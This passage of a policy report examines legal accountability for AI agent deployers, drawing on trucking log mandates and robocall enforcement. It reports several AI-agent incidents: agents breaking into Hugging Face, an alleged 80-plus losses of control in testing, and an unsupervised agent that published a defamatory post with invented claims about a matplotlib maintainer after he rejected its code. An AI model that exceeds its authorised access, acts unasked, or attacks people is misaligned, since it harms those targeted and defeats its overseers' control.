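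Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested this with data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Their control group was eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. They measured how much more the smaller carriers' records changed than the control group's.

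Compliance with the hours rules improved a great deal. The share of inspections that found hours violations fell from 6% before the mandate to 3.8% under light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement, according to Supply Chain Dive's report on an early version of the study. Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate. Large carriers' violation rates barely changed because they already had the devices and few violations, according to the researchers' EHS Today article, *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer*.

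Driving got worse on other measures. Single-truck carriers had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that these violations rose among carriers of every size, but more among small and medium-sized ones that had not used the devices before. In FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, Scott said the mandate had cut drivers' productivity, so they had to work faster. Criminologists call it offence displacement when people who can no longer break one rule unnoticed break another.

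The evidence on crashes is less clear. In the early version, crashes rose by 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks. The published paper reports only that small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to large carriers' and may have increased. The weekly crash totals in The Truckers Report's *Whoops ELD Mandate Actually Increases Accidents Unsafe Driving Behavior Says Report* were 1,717 before the mandate, 1,912 under light enforcement and 1,703 afterwards. But light enforcement covered the winter, when roads are worse, so the totals alone are weak evidence of the devices' effect.

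Comparing with the control group removes the effect of the season but not of every other difference. The eight companies in that group are very large, so anything that affected only small carriers in 2018, such as a rise in demand for their services, would look like an effect of the mandate. The finding on working hours is the firmest, because the effect was large and grew when enforcement tightened.

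Automatic logs changed the behaviour of the smallest operators most, which is encouraging for logging rules on agents. But those operators drive on public roads, where an officer can stop them and ask for the record, and there is no equivalent check for agents.

The rise in speeding shows that regulators need to take care over what they measure. Some clerks will respond to a minimum approval time by waiting until it has passed and then approving, and some payments will be made by card if the log covers only the bank tool. The log should therefore cover every tool that can affect outsiders, and the regulator should count misdirected payments and complaints as well as approval times.

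### Privacy and storage

A log of an agent's work also records information about people and businesses, such as when the clerk worked and which supplier was in financial trouble. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that the trucking mandate became a "backbone for corporate surveillance", because companies that had to buy the devices could easily add other monitoring. An employer could similarly use approval times, collected to protect outsiders, to rank its clerks by speed. This would encourage the hasty approvals that the log is supposed to expose. The law should bar employers from using the log this way.

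A log doesn't need to hold most of the personal content to show when an agent ran unattended. The entry for an email needs its time, recipient and approver, plus a cryptographic fingerprint of the text. The firm can keep the text elsewhere and delete it sooner than the log. Until then, anyone can check the text against the fingerprint, and deleting the text doesn't break the chain of log entries. If the text were part of the chain, a person's request to have it erased would force the firm to break the chain or refuse.

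Keeping the content separate also answers most of the objection about cost. Logging can add complexity and expense and slow a system down, according to the introduction to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025). How much depends on what the law asks for. Take the invented debt-collection firm whose agents send 100,000 messages a day. At one kilobyte per entry, six months of logs take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If the firm also had to keep everything the model read before each message, at 200 kilobytes a time, it would need about 3.7 terabytes. (The sizes are illustrations.)

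### Who should hold the log

A hobbyist who runs an agent at home usually holds the only copy of its log, and nobody else knows to ask for it. The person who lost a place in the Melbourne gym class had no reason to suspect an AI agent, and the case became public because Andrew told journalists about it. Storing the log elsewhere helps with some of these problems.

| Holder | Reason to falsify the log | Can it record approvals? | Does it work for hobbyists? |
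|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Strong, because the log may prove its own fault | Yes | Only if somebody knows to ask |
| Company that sells the finished agent | Weak for customers' mistakes, strong for faults in its product | Yes, if customers approve actions in its software | Yes, unless they assembled the agent themselves |
| Independent third party | Little, unless the deployer chooses and pays it | Only what the scaffold sends | Only if the scaffold sends it automatically |

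For small deployers, the most useful holder of the logs is the company that sells the agent, because it can keep logs for all its customers and an inspector can ask it about thousands of them. But it would also build up a detailed record of its customers' lives and businesses, which hackers would want. An independent holder would have the same problem if it stored whole logs. It could avoid this by storing only fingerprints of them, which reveal nothing useful to a thief.

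A workable rule would leave the full log with the deployer and have the scaffold send the log's latest fingerprint to an outsider every hour, with a count of the actions that nobody had approved. The deployer would have to be able to produce the log wherever it was stored, which would close the gap left by the AI Act's wording on control. For finished consumer products, the seller could do all this by default.

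None of these arrangements binds someone who connects a downloaded model to a home-made scaffold and switches off the logging. But the service the agent contacted may still have records. The gym's booking system, for example, could have recorded which account sent the cancellation request, and that might be the only log available to the person who lost the place.

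## Making the deployer pay for harm: strict liability and insurance

Someone harmed by an AI agent needs a legal rule that makes somebody pay, even if a log shows that the agent acted alone. Such a rule can cover harms that its drafters didn't think to list, but how well it works depends partly on what the victim has to prove.

### Negligence, vicarious liability and strict liability

Take an IT support company whose agent maintains its clients' databases. Each year there is a 5% chance that the agent will wipe a client's records and cause a loss of $2 million. For $20,000 a year, the company could keep separate backups and have a person approve every deletion, which would cut the chance to 1%. (All the figures for this company are invented for illustration.)

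Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the loss. American courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Here the precaution costs $20,000 and prevents $80,000 of expected harm (4% of $2 million), so skipping it is negligent. But the client has to prove what the company skipped, and there is little settled practice on how to configure an agent carefully.

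Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. If a technician carelessly wipes a client's records, the client has to prove only the technician's carelessness. The rule does not fit an AI agent neatly, because the law does not treat software as a person who can be careless. A company that replaces the technician with an agent may therefore become harder to sue. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the act would have been negligent if an employee had done it.

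Criminal law has a similar gap. Johnson quotes Paul Ohm's Senate testimony that the reports on the Hugging Face break-in would read like an indictment containing a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout.

Under strict liability, the company owes the $2 million no matter how careful it was, and the client only has to prove that the agent caused the loss. American courts apply this rule to activities such as blasting and keeping wild animals. They usually ask whether the activity remains highly dangerous even with reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. Agents are already common, and they mostly threaten money and data, so a legislature that wants strict liability for deployers will probably have to enact it.

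### Why strict liability also limits how much people use agents

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that both rules can lead people to take care, but that only strict liability also makes them consider how much of a risky activity to do.

Even with backups and approvals, the IT company's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, which is an expected harm of $20,000 a year. Under negligence, a careful company doesn't pay for that harm, so its clients bear it. Suppose the agent earns $30,000 a year before the company spends $20,000 on precautions. The company keeps $10,000 and runs the agent, although the precautions and expected harm together cost $40,000 a year. Under strict liability, the company would bear the full $40,000, so it would switch the agent off.

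The argument suits agents well because extra copies cost little. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the debt-collection firm set up its agents carefully, but rarely whether it needed 500 of them.

Under strict liability, a company that paid for backups owes as much when harm occurs as one that did nothing, but it will owe it only a fifth as often. Critics object that this punishes careful users, though the victim usually had no say in how the agent was set up. The objection is stronger when the fault lay in the model, which the deployer cannot retrain. In that case the deployer should be able to recover its payment from the developer.

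Strict liability can also suppress useful activity, because deployers do not collect all the benefits of what they do. Suppose the IT company's agent also saves clients $25,000 a year in lost working time, which the company cannot charge for. The agent's total benefit of $55,000 now exceeds its $40,000 cost, but the company would still switch it off under strict liability.

A legislature cannot measure such benefits for every agent, but it could limit strict liability to actions that harm outsiders and that no person approved, and leave the rest to negligence. The stricter rule would cover outsiders because, unlike clients, they cannot negotiate protection in a contract. Under this rule, a deployer that chose to run an agent unattended would bear the risk of that choice. Firms might have clerks approve every request without reading it to get the milder rule, unless they had to prove that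 each approval followed a real review.

### California's AB 316 and the lawsuits against OpenAI

California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Baker McKenzie notes that defendants can still offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (how far others share the blame). So in a negligence case, the IT company could not blame its agent but could still argue that it had taken reasonable care.

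Courts might have reached the same result without AB 316, which mainly saves claimants from having to argue the point. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong answer about bereavement fares, and awarded the passenger about C$800.

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in is an early test of the law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, filed on 29 September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, and cites AB 316 in case the company blames its agents. LASST's founder said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. LASST had to show its own injury, so it points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing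 regulators and the public. It asks for injunctions but not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The California Attorney General also sued OpenAI, on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory faces.

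The size of the penalty would depend on what the court counts. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. If the court instead counted a million misled users, it would owe $2.5 billion. (Both counts are illustrations.)

Neither suit seeks compensation for Hugging Face, and neither depends on strict liability, since the state's complaint is based entirely on what OpenAI knew and failed to do. OpenAI was also both developer and deployer, so even a clear ruling may leave the liability of a firm that runs another company's model largely unsettled.

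### The FTC chair's position

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, set out the federal position on agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ferguson wants to enforce existing law before considering new law. He objects to companies describing agents as if they were people, because he thinks this helps the companies avoid blame. He said that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

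This seems to be a change from 2024, when Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the law requires proof of substantial injury, and that the agency should not penalise a developer because others might misuse its product. The two positions are consistent if the FTC acts only after harm and pursues whoever used the tool, which would put most of the burden on deployers. But the agency has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

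The comparison with a tool works best when the agent did as instructed, but the worst incidents involved actions nobody had asked for. A speech is also not legally binding, and victims cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves. Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" may have more practical effect. Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and what limits applied.

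Victims of hacking can already sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests a claim based on recklessness, because a company that runs a capable hacking model with its safeguards off may be disregarding a known risk. But such a claim also requires intentional access, and no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carried out the intrusion. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026).

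### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to settle part of this by amending the hacking statute. Their AI Agent Accountability Act has separate tests for operators, meaning deployers, and developers. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes them:

- An operator is liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
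- A developer is liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent could hack.

Both would face criminal as well as civil liability, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government.

Neither test imposes strict liability. The developer's test is close to ordinary negligence, while the operator's is harder for a victim to meet because it depends on what the operator actually knew. A small firm that never looked into what its agent could do might escape liability, but a developer could not use that excuse. A "knew or should have known" test would suit both developers and operators. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help a supplier whose payment the invoice agent had sent to a fraudster.

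The bill is not law, and its wording may still change. Roll Call described the test for developer liability as "reckless design", which would be harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards. Reports also differ on whether the bill had been introduced by early October. Hawley's release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" it, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) says they had introduced it.

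Other bills target developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Under the bill text on congress.wiki, a developer would be liable for failing to exercise reasonable care in design, so that claim would again rest on negligence.

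### Strict liability in the EU

The EU does have strict liability, but it falls on producers. The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless. If the case is too technical for the victim to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

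Ordinary deployers are not producers under the directive, but a deployer can become one by substantially modifying a product outside the original maker's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. As under the AI Act, nobody yet knows which changes to an agent count as substantial. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, which leaves many home-made agents without a producer to sue.

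The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but companies cannot claim at all. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim. The IT company's business client could not claim for its lost records, and a person could not claim for losing a place in a gym class or money to a misdirected payment.

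The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped victims bring claims against deployers. It still required fault, but if a deployer of a high-risk system had ignored the provider's instructions, courts could have presumed that this caused the harm. Victims now depend on national laws, which vary. French law, for instance, makes people strictly liable for things in their custody, but it is unclear whether software counts as a thing.

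### When the deployer has too little to lose

Even under the strictest rule, a deployer cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the IT company has assets of $100,000. If the agent wipes a client's records, the company loses $100,000 and goes bankrupt, whether the court awards $100,000 or $2 million. Taking care reduces the chance of that loss from 5% to 1%, which saves the company only $4,000 on average (4% of $100,000). Care costs $20,000, so the company skips it, even though it would prevent $80,000 of expected harm (4% of $2 million).

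Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). With the figures above, strict liability persuades a company to take care only if it has at least $500,000 to lose, because care cuts its risk by 4 percentage points and 4% of $500,000 is $20,000. Under negligence, about $400,000 is enough, because a careful company owes nothing. Care then removes the whole 5% risk of liability, and 5% of $400,000 is $20,000. Strict liability therefore gives some small deployers less reason to take care than negligence does, if courts can tell who was careful.

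Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied how American firms responded as liability for hidden hazards, such as toxic chemicals, expanded. In 1990 they estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980, as large firms moved dangerous work into separate companies. This is easier to do with an AI agent than with a chemical process, because it takes only a new company, a set of passwords and a contract, with no plant or workers to move.

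### Insurance that rewards care

Legislatures usually deal with judgment-proof drivers by making insurance compulsory. The IT company would not buy full cover voluntarily, because the cover would cost at least $100,000 a year (5% of $2 million), while without it the company would expect to lose only $5,000 a year of its own assets.

The effect of compulsory insurance on how much care a deployer takes depends on whether the insurer checks what the deployer does. The table assumes that premiums equal expected claims, with nothing added for the insurer's costs or profit.

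| Arrangement | What care saves each year | Does the company take care? | What the victim can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $4,000 | No | $100,000 |
| Full cover, same premium for everyone | Nothing | No | $2 million |
| Full cover, lower premium for careful companies | $80,000 | Yes | $2 million |
| $750,000 of cover, lower premium for careful companies | $34,000 | Yes | $850,000 |

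Full insurance without monitoring gives the company less reason to take care than no insurance would, because it no longer risks even its own $100,000. The victim gets paid, but the harm happens five times as often as it would if the company took care. If the insurer assumes that nobody is careful, every company pays a premium of $100,000 a year, and careful companies may stop using agents. If the insurer monitors the company, the company pays $20,000 for care and $20,000 for the premium.

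Car insurance provides some evidence of this effect. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made it compulsory. In 2004 they reported that insurance had increased traffic deaths by making drivers less careful. Insurance presumably also made injured people more likely to receive compensation, but Cohen and Dehejia did not set out to value that benefit.

Insurers often encourage care with a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer bears. This works poorly for small deployers. Spending $20,000 on care would be worthwhile for the IT company only if its deductible were at least $500,000, five times what it owns. The insurer therefore has to look at the agent itself.

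An insurer can check on an AI agent more easily than on a driver. It can read the agent's settings, require notice when they change and collect the hourly count of unapproved actions. It could lower the premium if the bank enforces a spending limit, or refuse to cover deletions that nobody approved. But it has to pay for this work, and a rival can attract the same customers by asking fewer questions. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers generally do much less to reduce their customers' risks than other scholars have claimed.

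The amount of compulsory cover matters too. Most American interstate trucking firms must carry at least $750,000 of liability insurance, a figure that has not changed since the 1980s. In the table, that amount is enough to make the IT company careful, but it leaves the victim $1.15 million short. A drafter should link the minimum to inflation and base it on the harm the agents could do, since a company whose agents only message customers needs less cover than one whose agents can delete customers' records.

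### Insurers' exclusions and new agent policies

A legislature cannot usefully require insurance that insurers refuse to sell. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy, which rules out almost any claim connected with the use of AI. A deployer may therefore wrongly believe that its ordinary business policy covers its agent.

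Insurers lack records of past losses from agents, and they worry that many customers could suffer the same loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies like the careful IT company. If their accidents are independent, about ten will claim in a year, for $20 million in total, and the premiums will cover it. If they all use the same model and an update makes it delete records, they could claim $2 billion together. Even a well-run insurer would need a cap on such losses or a government guarantee.

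Other firms have begun to sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. The insurer therefore has to test the tool before covering it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, combines insurance for agents with a standard and audits against it. These policies come closest to insurance that rewards care, but they are aimed at businesses that can afford an assessment.

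For hobbyists, a separate audit would cost more than the expected harm. The company that sells a finished agent could buy one policy for all its users and include the cost in the subscription. If, for illustration, each user had a one in 100,000 chance a year of causing $50,000 of harm, the expected cost would be 50 cents per user per year. The seller already controls the default settings, so the insurer would have one product to check. Someone who builds an agent at home would remain uninsured unless their home insurance covers it.

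A law requiring insurance should first cover businesses whose agents take many unapproved actions that affect outsiders, and it should take effect only once several insurers offer suitable cover. Otherwise insurers would decide who may run an agent, and the businesses they refused would lack the appeal rights that applicants for a public licence have. Regulators can test whether insurance rewards care by asking ten insurers for two quotes on the same agent, one with approvals switched on and one with them off. If eight quote the same price for both, insurance is compensating victims without making deployers more careful.

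### Bonds and liability for suppliers

A bond is money that a deployer sets aside in advance and loses if its agent causes harm. In the example, the company would need about $500,000 at stake, counting its own assets, before taking care became worthwhile. Such a bond gives a clear incentive to take care and requires no inspection of the agent, but it shuts out any company that cannot raise the money, however careful. If a finance company posts the bond for a fee, it takes the same risk as an insurer and has to do the same checking. Bonds suit a few dangerous uses better than ordinary business. For example, an operator could be required to post one to get a licence to let an agent control a water supply.

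The alternative is to make a richer company pay what the deployer cannot, which lawyers call secondary liability. Suppose the seller of the IT company's agent were liable for the remaining $1.9 million. If the IT company took care, the seller would save an expected $76,000 a year, so the seller would have good reason to insist on backups or make the software refuse unapproved deletions. The seller might even cover the $20,000 cost of care.

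Secondary liability works only if the supplier can influence how the deployer runs the agent. The seller of a finished agent can change default settings and disconnect a customer who switches off the safeguards. A cloud company that only rents out computers cannot check whether its customers keep backups, so making it liable would raise its prices for careful and careless customers alike. Secondary liability should therefore fall on sellers of finished agents, unless a customer disabled a safeguard and the seller could not reasonably have prevented it.

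Suppliers of freely downloaded software would usually fall outside it, because they have no continuing relationship with users and often no money. If someone with few assets runs an agent built on such software, a victim may have nobody to collect from. Fines can go uncollected for the same reason, so drafters should not count on either fines or damages to control such deployers.

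## Reaching small, anonymous and offshore operators: what robocall enforcement shows

Since 1991, American lawmakers have tried to control robocalls, which are calls that an automatic dialler places or that play a recorded or artificial voice. Many are lawful, such as a pharmacy's reminder. The unlawful ones are cheap to make and often come from callers who are small, hidden or abroad and have little money to lose. There are published figures for how much the government fined these callers and how much it collected.

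### Damages of $500 a call

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally forbids robocalls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent, and recorded advertising calls to home lines without written consent. A recipient can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or for the actual loss if that is larger. If the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully, a court can raise the award to $1,500. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, can also fine callers. Recipients don't have to prove that the caller was careless, so the act imposes something close to strict liability.

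The act is a real threat to callers with money. In 2014 the bank Capital One and three debt-collection firms agreed to pay about $75 million to settle claims over automated calls to mobile phones. Even so, YouMail, a company that makes call-blocking software, estimated that the number of robocalls Americans received rose from 30.5 billion in 2017 to 58.5 billion in 2019.

One reason was that calls became much cheaper. Fifty years ago a long-distance call cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), while the wholesale price of a call to an American mobile is now under a cent a minute. Phone companies also used to round every call up to a full minute. Once they began billing in six-second steps, a call to somebody who hung up at once cost almost nothing.

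Callers are also hard to find. The systems that connect phone calls do not check the caller's number, because their designers assumed that only trusted companies would use them (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026, *Robocalls*). A caller can therefore display somebody else's number, which is called spoofing. More than 1,000 companies make up the North American network, and most calls pass through several of them. Each company's records show only which company handed it the call (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024, *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*).

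### What the government collected

In March 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the FCC had ordered $208.4 million in fines under the act since 2015 and that the government had collected $6,790, or about three cents for every $1,000. A single $120 million fine from May 2018 made up more than half of the total (*FCC, FTC Fined Robocallers More Than $1.5 Billion Since 2004*, 2019). An FCC spokesman quoted by Boing Boing (2019) said that many of the callers were individuals and small operations who could not always pay in full.

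The fines then grew larger. All four in this table were still unpaid when the FCC passed them to the Justice Department for collection.

| Fine ordered | Caller | Illegal calls | Amount | Passed to Justice Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Adrian Abramovich | 96 million | $120 million | August 2018 |
| March 2021 | John Spiller and Jakob Mears | At least 1 billion | $225 million | June 2023 |
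| August 2023 | Roy Cox, Aaron Jones and their companies | About 5.2 billion | $299,997,000 | September 2023 |
| September 2024 | Steve Kramer | One campaign, before an election | $6 million | December 2024 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Imposes Record $225 Million Fine for Spoofed Health Insurance Robocalls* (2021) reports that Spiller and Mears posed as well-known health insurers. The Cox and Jones operation, which sold car warranties, never paid its fine or replied to the FCC. The FCC had based that fine on a random sample of 33,333 calls, and it came to $9,000 per sampled call but less than six cents for each call the operation made. Fierce Network's *FCC fines auto warranty robocallers nearly $300 million* reports that Cox and Jones were already under lifetime bans, so they had ignored a legal order before the fine.

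The FCC cannot sue to collect its own fines. Between January 2018 and November 2023, it sent nine cases to the Justice Department, which actively pursued two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). The department often cannot find the callers or has more urgent work. In 2024 it won a $9.9 million judgment against an Idaho man, but neither agency collected any penalty under the robocall law that year.

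A caller also loses little by ignoring the FCC. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the agency's fines do not bind anyone until the Justice Department wins a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the department has five years to sue, and that the fine meanwhile accrues no interest or late-payment penalty. In the Spiller case, more than two of those five years had passed before the case reached the department.

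The FTC has done better by suing callers. By 2019 it had collected $121 million, or 8%, of the $1.5 billion that courts had awarded it since 2004. It now says it has collected nearly $400 million since 2003, from 173 lawsuits. A regulator of AI agents should therefore have the power to sue in its own name, though even the FTC has not collected most of the money it was awarded.

### The deterrence sum

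Suppose a caller makes ten million illegal calls. At $500 each, the damages come to $5 billion. But the caller has only $50,000 that a court could reach, and the chance of being caught is 1%. The expected loss is 1% of $50,000, which is $500. (The caller's assets, odds and victims are invented for illustration.)

Tripling damages to $1,500 a call raises the total to $15 billion, but the caller's expected loss stays at $500 because the caller has only $50,000. Raising the chance of being caught to 10% increases the expected loss to $5,000.

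The likely gain is much larger. Ten million calls of six seconds each, at a cent a minute, cost $10,000. If the calls find 100 victims who each lose $1,835, the median loss Americans reported for phone fraud in 2025, the caller makes $173,500 after costs. Even a caller who was certain to be caught and to lose the whole $50,000 would make a profit.

This is the judgment-proof problem combined with a low chance of detection. The calculation leaves out prison, which can deter people whom fines do not. It also assumes that the caller has already hidden or spent the proceeds by the time a court acts.

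Blocking calls would cut the caller's expected profit far more than raising the damages. If phone companies refused 95% of the calls, the caller would find five victims and take in about $9,200, roughly $174,000 less than before. The expected penalty, by comparison, is $500. The caller might respond by dialling more numbers, since unanswered calls are free, but would need to dial 20 times as many to take in as much as before.

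### The fake Biden call

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid $150 for the recording. The calls displayed the number of a local political figure who was not involved.

The next month the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 act, so callers need consent to use them. The ruling closed a possible loophole without new legislation, and agencies that regulate AI agents could do the same where an old law is broad enough. But the ruling added a duty for callers who were already ignoring the law. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a separate law against spoofing. He didn't pay, and two months later the FCC referred the debt to the Justice Department.

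The phone company was easier to reach. Lingo Telecom had put the calls on the network and vouched for the displayed number, although that number belonged to someone other than its customer. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, and in August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more thoroughly. Lingo had reasons to settle that Kramer lacked, because it was a business with a known name and address and a future in the industry.

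### Tracing, signing and striking off

Congress began to shift the burden to phone companies in 2019 with the TRACED Act. The act and the rules that followed created three tools.

The first is traceback, in which a consortium of phone companies asks the company that delivered a suspicious call which company it got the call from, and so on back until it reaches the caller's own phone company or can trace the call no further. Since January 2024, each company has had 24 hours to answer.

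The second is authentication, known as STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company digitally signs the call, attesting to how well it knows the caller and whether the caller may use the displayed number. The company that delivers the call can use this information to block it or label it as likely spam.

Finally, phone companies must certify in a public register, the Robocall Mitigation Database, what they are doing to stop illegal calls. Other phone companies must refuse traffic from any company not listed. Removal from the register therefore puts a phone company out of business, without the regulator having to collect a fine.

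Cutting off traffic works well against a known target. In 2022 the FCC told American phone companies to stop carrying traffic linked to the Cox and Jones operation, and car-warranty robocalls fell by 99%, a year before the record fine. Prasad and colleagues found a similar result in an FTC project against phone companies that let illegal calls into the country. They identified robocall campaigns by their recordings, and about 99% of the campaigns the project targeted stopped. The campaigns that continued had spread their calls over as many as ten phone companies.

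The campaigns the project investigated made up only 5.5% of the robocalls in the study, and on average the investigation came 387 days after the first observed call. The 99% figure may also overstate the project's effect. The researchers defined a campaign by its recording, so a caller who recorded a new message would look like one who had stopped. Some campaigns would also have ended within a year without an investigation.

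Caller ID authentication has worked less well than hoped. Older phone equipment drops the signature in transit, and only about 45% of calls carry a full one, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Independent reports that 44% of phone companies had fully installed the system by September 2025, down from 47% a year earlier. Prasad and colleagues found that the remaining robocallers had adapted to it. The FCC maintains that the system works when phone companies install it properly, but a signature can be trusted only if the company that signs the call can be, as the Lingo case showed.

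Completed tracebacks also led the caller's phone company to warn or cut off the caller less often, in 69% of cases in 2024 compared with 84% in 2023. Tracebacks in 2024 identified 714 phone companies, 275 of them for the first time. A new phone company is easy to set up with rented servers and few staff.

The FCC used the register sparingly until August 2025, when it removed 185 companies and then more than 1,200 others. Any effect is hard to see in the totals. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* gives YouMail's estimates of 52.8 billion calls in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, including lawful calls. Telemarketing and scam calls rose from 2.14 billion a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025, according to CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month*. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025)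 reports that this was a six-year high.

The 2026 figures are mixed. In July, YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) put the year's volume about 13% below the year before. But ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported 4.35 billion calls for July, the most in a year and about the same as in July 2025. The longer-term trend is a little better. Using phone numbers set up to attract robocalls, Prasad and colleagues estimated that unsolicited calls had fallen by 25% to 50% over several years, though they could not attribute the drop to any single cause.

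For agents, the speed of a cut-off matters as much as the power to order one. The FCC notifies a phone company, then issues an initial finding, then a final order, after which other companies have 30 days to stop taking its traffic. In April 2024 it notified a company called Veriwave about calls offering tax relief. Veriwave did not reply, and the initial finding came 95 days later. An agent can do all its damage in an afternoon, so a regulator needs the power to order a temporary suspension on the first day and hear the deployer's objections afterwards.

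### The agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting tool that people download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an AI agent with the GitHub account MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib's code. The project requires a human who understands each new piece of code, so Shambaugh rejected the change, as he recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

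The agent searched the web for information about him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The post presented invented details as facts. The agent later posted an apology but left the original post online. The request, the blog post and the apology all happened within 59 hours of continuous activity.

Nobody traced the operator. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and then the operator wrote anonymously to explain. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them. He reproduces the operator's account in a later post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) republished.

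The operator had set the agent up as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, the scaffold used in the Melbourne gym case, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. The operator supervised it mostly through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

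The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. Nobody else could check this, because the only full log was on the operator's machine. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted alone, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5% chance that a person had written the post. A duty on deployers would make the operator responsible in the first two cases, so a victim should not have to prove which of them is true.

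The duties in earlier sections would have done little here without the operator's name. The operator had given up sign-off by telling the agent not to ask for it. Shambaugh might have had a defamation claim, but it would have been against an unknown person who might have had no money to pay damages.

A traceback might have found the operator. GitHub hosted both the account and the blog, so investigators could have asked it for the email address and internet connection behind them. The model companies would probably have had payment details, and could have searched their records for the text of the attack, as Anthropic searched its transcripts for break-ins. Today a victim would have to sue an unnamed defendant and get a court to order each company to hand over its records, which few people would do over a blog post.

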